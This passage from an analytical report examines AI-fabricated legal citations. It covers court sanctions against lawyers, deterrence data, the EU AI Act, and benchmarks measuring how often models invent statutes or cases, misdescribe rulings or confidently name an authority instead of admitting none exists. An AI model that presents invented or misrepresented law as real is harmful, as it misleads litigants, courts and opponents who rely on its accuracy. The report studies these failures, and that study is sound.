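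When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer admitted the errors and took full responsibility. A staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and the lawyer had then worked on it for six hours. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, but this was the first appeal brief he had written this way, and he did not know the program well.

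The court held that lawyers must check citations whatever tool they use, and that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities, but did not fine him.

*Farris* supports both sides. The lawyer had six hours and access to the database that holds the real cases, so it's hard to say he couldn't have checked. But Farris himself did nothing wrong. He didn't choose the lawyer or the software, and his appeal had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. Holding the lawyer responsible identifies who should have prevented the harm, but it protects Farris only if the lawyer actually checks.

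The case also shows the limits of looking only for invented authorities. In decisions up to mid-December 2025, fabricated citations were the most common type of error, according to Social Science Space. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that by February 2026, the Fifth Circuit was describing a problem that often took the form of false quotes or false statements of law. These errors are harder to find because the cited case is real.

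### A suspension in Ohio, and who pays

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases. The case, reported in Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), resembles *Mata*. The lawyer represented a security company that was suing the city of Cleveland. The city told the federal court that it could not find four of the cases in her brief, and the court ordered her to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names before she admitted that she had used AI and could not find the cases she had originally cited.

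The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases. But the suspension covers much more than AI. The complaint against her concerned five clients, and a couple in a dispute over a roof had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By the time of her disciplinary hearing, she had not paid any of the court-ordered penalties. The AI penalty is just over 1% of the roughly $647,000 she owes. It would therefore be misleading to cite her suspension as the usual penalty for four invented cases.

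The financial harm to an opponent is clearer in other cases. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes one from Alabama, where a court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it had spent dealing with AI fabrications. The court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog recounts *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided shortly before *Farris*, in which the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over more than 24 fake citations and other misconduct. Sarah Reddick, of the law firm Dinsmore & Shohl, puts the cost to the two lawyers at more than $100,000.

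Opponents can recover their money only if someone spots the problem. The law firm AALRR describes a California dispute between former partners over who should keep their dog. One partner's lawyer cited an invented case called "Twigg", and no one noticed until it was too late. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers have a professional obligation to review the other side's citations too. That's sensible advice, but it means that a careless user can create work for the opposing lawyer, whose client usually pays for it by the hour.

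Judges lose time as well. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes Lee Dunst, a New York magistrate judge who found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist. Dunst complained of having "no choice but to survey the case law" on lawyers' misuse of AI when the court had only a routine point of procedure to decide.

### Have sanctions reduced the filings?

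If responsibility lies with the user, penalties ought to make users more careful. The publicity around *Mata* did not prevent a large rise in recorded cases, and formal guidance apparently did not either. The American Bar Association warned lawyers about generative AI in July 2024, and Charlotin added dozens of cases after that. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom judges criticized in four cases within 30 days. That lawyer's record is weak evidence about deterrence, though, because all four documents could have been filed before the first judge objected.

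Recorded cases fell 19% from the first quarter of 2026 to the third. Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly totals as 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the final quarter. Some of the drop may disappear as more decisions come to light. Charlotin's total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, but only 117 cases in the database date from the final quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters.

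Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. If he is right, developers have prevented errors that fines did not, which weakens the argument for holding users responsible instead of looking at the model. But the quarterly totals can't confirm his explanation, because more careful lawyers would also produce fewer cases.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a rough test of whether sanctions work. Lawyers risk their fees, reputation and licence, while self-represented litigants have less to lose and often receive only a warning. If sanctions were working well, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. In Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025, they accounted for 114 of 274 American cases, or 42%. Between then and Vaquill's count a year later, the database gained about 473 cases involving lawyers and 725 involving self-represented litigants,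 so the lawyers' share of the new cases was 39%. This change is small and could easily be due to different handling of borderline entries in the two counts. Lawyers may also have taken up AI faster than other people, in which case a steady share would conceal a real improvement. Still, there is no sign of a dramatic effect.

Penalties may do more to change what lawyers do after they are caught than before. Vaquill quotes the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche* when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Lawyers therefore have a good reason to confess quickly. The size of a penalty is also a poor guide to how bad the original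 error was, since two lawyers who file the same invented case can receive very different punishments.

Most recorded cases end without heavy punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of its 587 entries involving lawyers, about one in five. In the 158 entries with a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000, and some of those sums were the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

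### Can someone without a legal database check a citation?

A duty to check makes sense only if users can check, and they now can for the simplest error, a citation to a source that doesn't exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, that lets anyone type in a case reference and see whether the case exists. A tenant in England can likewise search the government's legislation website for the Residential Notice Act 2021 and find that it isn't there.

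Free access to case law does not guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion when they can't find a case. Schwartz knew about free websites for looking up cases, and he searched for *Varghese*. When he couldn't find it, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to obtain, because he didn't believe ChatGPT could make up a case. A litigant with no legal training has even more reason to blame the search rather than the chatbot.

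The other types of error are harder to detect. As Hicks explains, the lookup tool shows that a case exists but not that it supports the point, which someone has to check by reading the case carefully. To discover the error in *Farris*, a reader would have had to work out that the court in *Anthony* ruled as it did because of a counting rule. The tenant would have to do similar work to discover that the chatbot had misdescribed *Pease v Carter*. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case usually requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. The established ones require a paid subscription. The Free Law Project is building a free one but had not finished it as of November 2026.

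Some wrong answers contain no citation. "Two months, and he doesn't need a reason" gives the tenant nothing to look up. To check it, the tenant would have to suspect that the law had changed, find the current guidance and read it correctly, which means redoing the research.

Courts nevertheless tend to apply the same duty to everyone. In *Sheerer v. Panas*, decided in March 2026, a California appeals court warned that its rules against AI hallucinations also cover people without lawyers, according to *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about attorneys' fees. The court imposed no penalty. One of the New York litigants in Bloomberg Law's report said that without a lawyer, he had no access to specialized legal tools.

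The courts' rule is understandable because an invented case misleads a judge just as much when an amateur files it, and the opponent still has to pay someone to look it up. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that several courts have complained about the extra work and that reformers hope AI will help people who could never afford to bring a case. A strict rule may be right for the courtroom, but it doesn't make litigants better at checking what they file.

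The argument for user responsibility is a good guide to measurement for a law firm with a database and a checking routine, but a weak one for self-represented litigants, who file most of the invented law that American courts find. In the calculation about the two law offices, the second factor was the share of bad briefs that nobody catches. That share is close to 100% for a person who can't check, so the number of uncaught bad briefs depends almost entirely on the model's error rate.

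Holding the user responsible does even less good outside court, where users have no judge to satisfy and the person harmed, like the New York waiter, may not be the user. Penalizing a tenant who moved out too early would be pointless, since the mistake has already harmed that tenant.

A developer also can't estimate the risk of a whole system without knowing how often its model is wrong. So the argument for judging systems in use supports considering checks and users while still measuring the model's error rate.

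### Vendors, developers and the EU's AI Act

More than one party can be to blame. Pfefferkorn holds that lawyers are responsible for every word they sign, but also that companies selling AI for legal research should not oversell it or hide its shortcomings. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin tracked such companies' advertising and found that most overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. If an advertisement persuades a lawyer that a tool doesn't invent things, it is part of the reason the lawyer didn't check the tool's output.

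The AI Incident Database (2026), a public record of harms involving AI, divides the roles in *Farris* similarly. It lists Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, as an alleged developer of the system, the lawyer as the person who deployed it, and Farris among those harmed. The Sixth Circuit had no reason to consider whether Thomson Reuters was liable to anyone. Courts sanction the people who sign the filings before them, so a long list of sanctions against users is not evidence that developers were blameless.

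Courts decide whether a developer is liable in a different kind of case. A fairly close example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation claim in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a real lawsuit accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. The ruling doesn't settle what a court should do when someone believes a chatbot's answer and suffers a loss because of it, such as a tenant who loses a home.

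The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, might seem to support user responsibility because it classifies many systems by their intended use. A system counts as high-risk if it is meant to help a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, or to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. If a model gave the same wrong notice period in a judge's research tool and in a tenant's general chatbot, only the judge's tool would count as high-risk. A lawyer's drafting software usually would not.

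But the Act makes suppliers as well as users responsible for safety. The supplier of a high-risk system must make it suitably accurate and state in the instructions how accurate it is, and the organization that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the administration of justice. From then on, European law will treat the accuracy of a judge's research tool as part of what makes it safe to use.

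## Whether newer models and legal research tools make fewer errors

The case for a separate accuracy measure rests on the assumption that legal errors become rarer as models improve. Test results up to November 2026 support this for only some types of error. The best models now hardly ever invent a statute. But when they research a difficult legal question, even if they can search the web and a database of judgments, nearly half of their answers miss something essential or cite a source that fails verification.

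### Invented statutes

The newest figures on invented law come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave 33 models 500 test cases drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool that searched the statutes, and then with a prompt that included the sections the court had relied on.

The researchers looked up the sections that the models cited in a collection of 106,041 sections of Thai law. They counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no section with that number, and they left out any citation that the collection could not settle. These are the results for the five best models when they answered from memory:

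| Model | Sections cited | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

Fable 5.1 may still invent a section sometimes, but probably in fewer than 1 in 2,000 citations. If each citation carried an independent risk of 1 in 2,000, a run of 6,157 citations with no invented sections would happen less than 5% of the time.

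Weaker models did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented 11.1%, even though its developer had trained it specifically for legal work. About four-fifths of all the invented citations named a law that did not exist, such as the Residential Notice Act 2021. The rest cited nonexistent sections of real laws.

Models that used the search tool almost stopped inventing sections. All 13 proprietary models invented few or none when they had the tool, but several small models kept inventing them because they seldom or never ran a search.

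A model can cite a real section of law and still give the wrong answer. When the researchers supplied the sections the court had relied on, the proprietary models reached the same verdict as the court in 72% to 92% of their answers. Even the best model therefore disagreed with the court about one time in twelve, although it didn't have to find the relevant law itself. A chatbot could quote the right housing Act to the tenant in Leeds and still apply it wrongly.

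These results may not carry over to invented cases, which are the errors American courts mostly punish. A country's statutes are a limited set that a model can largely learn, but courts add new judgments every day, and most are obscure.

### Research questions with search tools

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has a harder test of American law, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers both cases and statutes. Practising lawyers wrote its 413 research questions. Each question came with criteria, about nine on average, that a correct answer had to meet. The 13 models tested, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and court opinions and had up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all of its sources checked out.

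Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers passing, and GPT-5.5 came second with 40.0%. Without search tools, their pass rates were only 8.7% and 6.8%. Most failing answers were partly right, and Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks when graders gave partial credit. But on 29.5% of questions, the models missed at least one criterion in the highest category, which the lawyers used for central legal conclusions. In another 4.3% of runs, the model met every criterion and failed only because a link was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

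Pass rates varied widely by subject. Averaged across the models, 44.2% of answers about health law passed, compared with 14.9% of those about family law, an area where many people go to court without a lawyer. The models also did worse when authorities conflicted, passing 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several sources and 29.9% of the others.

Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, and three models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, tied for second with 55.29%. The leaderboard seems to cover only about half of the 413 questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but a gain of 13 percentage points is probably too large to come only from the choice of questions.

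Newer models do not always score higher, though. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.48%, five points below the older Opus 5, even though each question took more than three times as long and cost more than three times as much. On a test of this size, a five-point gap could be chance, but the result shows no improvement.

Two other Vals AI tests show similar results. On the *LegalBench leaderboard*, which covers shorter legal reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 87.03%, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5, scores 88.56%. The remaining errors may be very hard to fix, or some answers in the key may be wrong, in which case better models wouldn't help. The *HLAB-Vals-1.1 leaderboard* covers complete pieces of legal work for a client. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.08%, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest general models, scores only 16.25%.

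### When no case supports the point

A lawyer may ask for a supporting case when none exists. A good research tool would report that it found nothing, but models often return the closest match.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on 5,314 passages from American judgments. Each passage cites a case, but the description of what that case decided is blanked out, and the model has to pick the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right description in the list with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer.

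The six chat models in the test often chose a wrong description anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, choosing wrongly in 37.8% of these passages, while the much older GPT-4o-mini did so in 85.6%. Recent models still make this error, since the six included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Stronger models might do better, because these are all fairly cheap and Demir ran them with very little step-by-step reasoning.

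Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, chose a wrong description in 30.1% of the passages that had no correct description. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the passages that did have a correct description, while every chat model did this less than 8% of the time. This caution suits a lawyer, because a mistaken "none" leads only to a few minutes of extra searching.

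Models that work from memory have even more trouble admitting that they don't know. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described disputes from 1,000 real American judgments to 21 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and asked which cases the court had cited. The best model on this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. Low scores don't prove that the models invented cases, since they could have named real and relevant ones that the court had not cited. But 20 of the 21 models named a specific authority instead of admitting doubt in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers.

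Larger models and models with legal training did little better. When Chen and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty, the models produced fewer confident fabrications, but their citations were no more accurate. This fits the view that answering legal questions accurately and expressing uncertainty are separate skills.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how fabricated case citations have changed over time. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so these were the models self-represented litigants were most likely to use.

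The researchers took real court filings that contained AI hallucinations and wrote prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt describes a woman who wants to sue without paying court fees. A magistrate judge has recommended denying her request, and the model has to draft her objection and cite relevant cases.

The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked them on Westlaw and on CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference number belonged to different cases. They did not count real cases that the model had misdescribed, so the full error rates must be higher.

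The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large between the GPT-4o release and GPT-5.1 (p = 0.001).

The number of false citations that a judge or opponent has to find also depends on how many citations there are:

*expected false citations per document = citations per document × share that are false*

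Eight models each answered 92 prompts, producing 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. The table assumes that every model cited exactly 11 cases per document. The last column also assumes that each citation is independent of the others.

| Model | Share false | Expected false citations per document | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 2.8 | 96% |
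| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 0.14 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 0.72 | 53% |

On these assumptions, more than half of the documents GPT-5.1 drafted would contain at least one false citation. The real share may be lower, because false citations probably cluster in documents about unfamiliar topics.

The newer models cited more cases per document than the older ones, which reduces the benefit of a lower error rate. If GPT-3.5 cited six cases per document and GPT-5.1 cited 16, GPT-3.5 would average 1.5 false citations per document and GPT-5.1 about 1.05. The error rate would have fallen by roughly three-quarters, but the number of false citations per document would have fallen by only 30%.

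Newer models also chose less famous cases, which are harder to check. Other courts had typically cited GPT-3.5's cases more than 500 times each, compared with only 105 times for one GPT-4o model's cases. Obscure cases can't fully explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, because the GPT-4o models drew on the widest range of cases and one of them had the lowest error rate.

The series covers one company's free products, which are not always its most capable models. It ends with GPT-5.1, so it can't show whether the rate fell again with GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. But it shows that a new default model can be worse than an old one at something as basic as citing real cases.

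### From the first legal AI tools to current ones

People still quote error rates from much older systems. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked models questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the court record. For questions harder to check, they asked twice and looked for contradictions. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

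Checking a model's answers for contradictions misses any mistake the model makes twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about what a case had decided. The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were right.

Legal publishers promoted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy for hallucination. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of the publishers' products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and Westlaw's research tool had the highest rate.

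Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had complained that an earlier version of the study tested one of its other products instead of the Westlaw tool. After the researchers added the Westlaw tool, the company replied that it had found about 90% accuracy in its own tests on the kinds of questions customers asked. LexisNexis, its main rival, said it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers.

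Little public evidence is available about the publishers' current products. According to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, key companies did not take part in a comparison of legal research tools by Vals AI. Until they join independent tests, customers have to rely mostly on the companies' own figures.

Researchers can still build and test similar systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight of them in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* Each combined one of four models with either BM25, a search method that looks for matching words, or E5, which looks for similar meaning. The 317 questions covered the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French.

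The researchers divided each answer into separate factual claims. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or simply didn't support it. These are the results for five of the eight systems, including the best and the worst:

| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers with at least one | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
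| GPT-5 with E5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama3-8B with BM25 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama3-8B with E5 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 with BM25 was the best system overall. On GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims contained errors, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so 20.1% of them contained at least one error. A developer could advertise the 1.5%, but the 20.1% matters more to someone who reads a whole answer.

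The search method greatly affected the error rate, so a better model doesn't guarantee a more accurate product. GPT-5 made errors in far more answers with E5 than with BM25, and with E5 it did worse than the older GPT-4.

Das and colleagues also used 142 questions that a legal expert had written separately. Some contained a false premise, as did a question in the original benchmark about how the GDPR requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's false-premise questions about the civil code, GPT-5 with E5 made errors in 38.7% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4 with E5. On those about the GDPR, the error rates were 23.1% for GPT-5 with E5 and 11.5% for GPT-4 with E5.

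Ordinary users are likely to ask questions that rest on a mistake about the law. A tenant might write, "My landlord doesn't need a reason, so do I get two months or three?" *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that when self-represented litigants rely on popular misconceptions about the law, a model will probably accept them and base its answer on them.

Das and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's errors were less severe, because its answers contradicted the evidence outright less often. This is hard to judge from their figures. On the expert's GDPR questions, for example, 18.3% of the answers from GPT-4 with E5 contained a contradicted claim, but only 4.2% contained a hallucinated claim of any kind. That is impossible if both measures compare the same claims with the same evidence, so they probably work differently.

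### Well-known and lesser-known laws

A model's error rate also depends heavily on which jurisdiction's law the question is about. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three free-to-access models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which covers many of the same subjects. The test had 60 questions about each law, in both English and Arabic.

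When Alrajeh asked which article governed a matter, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but gave a wrong article in 60% to 77% of their answers about the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, so the gap apparently came from the models' weaker knowledge of the Saudi law.

Alrajeh calls these wrong answers fabrications, but most of them cited a real article that dealt with something else, which makes them closer to misrepresented authority. On the Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. A reader is unlikely to notice such an error without checking the law itself. The models' stated confidence was at least 80% for 91% of the fabrications, so it would not help the reader either.

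The study is small because usage limits on the free models let Alrajeh collect only 372 of 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Gemini. Stronger models may largely close this gap, since the best models in the Thai test did well from memory on a body of law that is also much less prominent online than the GDPR. But users in Riyadh would get far too favourable an impression of these three models from a legal benchmark made up mostly of famous American and European laws.

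### Can AI check the citations?

If models keep making these errors, software could still catch them before they reach a court. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted false citations, altered quotations and other errors in half of them. The other 300 were hand-checked answers from Dahl and colleagues' study. They then had AI agents look for errors in the texts by searching CourtListener and the web.

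They measured recall, the share of real errors that the agent found, and precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, for an F1 score of 55.0%. In other words, it found most of the errors, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Its recall varied by type of error:

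| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented case | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% |

GPT-5 therefore did best on the errors that anyone can check with a free lookup tool. It had the most trouble with page numbers, partly because many free copies of judgments don't include the official ones. It also missed about one in six misrepresented cases, which are more likely to mislead a judge.

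Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. A law firm with time to investigate false alarms might still prefer GPT-5, because it missed fewer errors.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that did not turn up there. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported about two-thirds of these (65.9%) as false. GPT-5 made the same mistake with only 25.0%, and it often looked for other evidence that the case existed. A self-represented litigant who relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash might delete a correct citation.

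False alarms also become a bigger problem as the models that write the briefs improve. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 200 of 1,000 citations are false, it gives 180 correct warnings and 40 false alarms. If only ten are false, it gives nine correct warnings and about 50 false alarms. People who see mostly false alarms may start ignoring all the warnings.

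Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting an answer from the best chat model only if a decision model agreed with it. A person reviewed the remaining questions, so this method works for a law office but not for someone using a chatbot alone.

Automated checking can already catch many invented cases before a lawyer files a brief that cites them. The agents also found more than ten typing errors that the people who wrote the old briefs had missed. But GPT-5 needed about 15 steps to check each short excerpt, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations.

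### What the trend means for the accuracy argument

Supporters of a separate accuracy measure would keep a benchmark out of the safety score if its results closely follow general capability. For legal errors, the evidence is mixed because the results vary with the type of error and the models tested.

Invented statutes mostly fit this argument. In the Thai test, one weak model invented statutes in more than half of its citations and the best models in almost none, so a benchmark of invented statutes would largely measure how capable a model is. Among the top five models, however, errors are so rare that a correlation with capability would depend on whether a model had made one mistake or four in several thousand citations.

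Overall legal performance shows a similar split. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 13 models' Thai scores with their scores on a general index of intelligence and found a rank correlation of 0.67. Among the top eight models on the index, the correlation was only 0.19. Eight models are too few to establish much, and the Claude models could use more reasoning on the index than on the Thai test. Still, the developer of a leading model can't assume that the next general improvement will also improve its legal answers.

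The false case citations in the ChatGPT series are the result that fits the accuracy argument least well. GPT-5.1 is generally more capable than GPT-4o, but it invented or misnamed cases about five times as often as the best GPT-4o release. If later models continue this pattern, this kind of error will correlate only weakly with capability. Supporters of the argument exclude errors from safety metrics because they correlate strongly with capability, so they would have to accept false citations as a candidate for the safety score or give a different reason for leaving them out, such as the limited time of safety staff.

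This conclusion is conditional because the series contains only eight models from one company, and the three rates given here are too few to calculate a reliable correlation. Researchers could settle it by giving the same 92 prompts to a wide range of current models, with and without search, and comparing the results with the models' general ability.

People who use cheaper models can still often encounter errors that the best models no longer make. In the Thai test, Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $1.74 per question with search. The smallest models cost around a tenth of a cent, and several of them still invented laws. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which cost about two cents, invented almost none when it could search. The developer of a cheap legal chatbot can therefore largely avoid invented laws now by using a modest model that reliably looks up the law.

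## Outdated rules, contested law and the difficulty of scoring answers

The error rates in the previous section all depend on somebody deciding which answers were wrong. If a developer is going to hold back a release because of such a rate, it needs to know that the errors are real. How sure it can be depends on what the person or program marking the answers has to check. These are the main questions, roughly from easiest to hardest:

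1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it still in force?
5. Does it apply to this place and this person?
6. Would lawyers agree on what it means?

### Databases and answer keys with gaps

Looking up a citation shows only whether the source is in the database. Ovcharov tested this with 400 answers from four models to questions about Ukrainian law. Software extracted the statute articles cited in the answers and looked them up in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. Ovcharov then repeated the lookups in a version of the database built about ten weeks later, which held 331 million citation records instead of about 467,000. For the same answers, the share of citations that seemed to be invented fell from 15–21%, depending on the model, to 0.1–1.1%.

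A separate register of legislation showed that the larger database was much more accurate. Ovcharov checked 54 citations that the smaller database had rejected, all from a fifth system, and every one was a real article, including provisions on customs offences and war crimes. The larger database rejected only four of 1,108 different citations. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was real, and the last may have been repealed.

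The small database went wrong because courts cite some articles constantly and others hardly ever. If it holds a random share *p* of all citation records, and *k* records mention an article, then:

*chance that the article is in the database = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose a model cites 100 real articles. Courts have cited 80 of them 500 times each and the other 20 ten times each. If the database holds 1% of the records, each common article has a 99.3% chance of being in it, but each rare one has a 9.6% chance. The lookup would reject about 19 of the 100 citations, giving an apparent hallucination rate of 19% even though the model invented nothing. If the database held half of the records, the lookup would probably reject none.

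This mistake is easy to make. The first version of Ovcharov's own paper treated the small database's rejections as hallucinations, and the result seemed believable partly because it was close to published error rates for American legal research tools.

With the large database, the four models scored so similarly that 100 questions could not separate any two of them. That is a problem for a ranking, but not for a pass-fail test, which only has to catch a model that invents law. A person can investigate four rejected citations in an afternoon, though case law would take longer because free databases of judgments have more gaps.

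Answer keys written by lawyers have gaps too. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in American states. The key came from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile. A research tool called STARA scored 83% against this key. The researchers then checked the 181 laws that had been counted as STARA's mistakes and found that 135 were real laws the survey had missed, which raised its accuracy to 92%.

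Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and they didn't correct the scores of its two commercial rivals in the same way. They did check a sample of the rivals' apparent mistakes and found that most were genuine. Still, a developer that trusted the original answer key would have counted many of the lawyers' omissions as errors by STARA.

### Quotations and claims

A program can compare a quotation with its source word by word, but it needs the right version of the source. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give the example of a Thai rule that divides a divorcing couple's property equally. The rule used to refer to the man and the woman, but since 2025 it has referred to the spouses. A model that quoted the old wording would fail a comparison with the current text, even though each person's share is the same.

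Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder because someone has to read and understand the source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well AI models do this. They used a model to write short descriptions of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, like the ones lawyers put in brackets after a citation. They then had the model distort the accurate ones, either by contradicting the decision or by adding something the decision never mentioned. Seven models read the full decisions and labelled each of the 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found.

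The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it apparently also wrote the claims, which may have helped. On average, the seven models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it didn't address. Some distortions were much harder to catch than others:

| What was wrong with the claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| It changed a condition or limit on the ruling | 97% |
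| It reversed the outcome | 96% |
| It swapped one name or statute for another | 91% |
| It confused the majority with the dissent | 86% |
| It added a plausible detail | 81% |
| It mentioned an argument that the court never discussed | 80% |
| It brought in a precedent that the court never cited | 72% |

These mistakes would distort a safety score if a developer used a model as the judge. As with the citation checkers, false alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. At the seven models' average error rates, if 10 of 1,000 claims had no support, the reported error rate would be 3.0%, compared with a true rate of 1%. If the number of unsupported claims doubled to 20, the reported rate would rise only to 3.8%. The best model in the test made far fewer mistakes, but a lawyer should still read the claims it rejects and a sample of those it accepts.

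Parts of the answer key are debatable. One claim described a case as an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law that the driver had broken. Demir and Canbaz therefore mark the claim as unsupported, though they accept that it is legally accurate. Many lawyers would probably not object to it.

### How a correct answer becomes false

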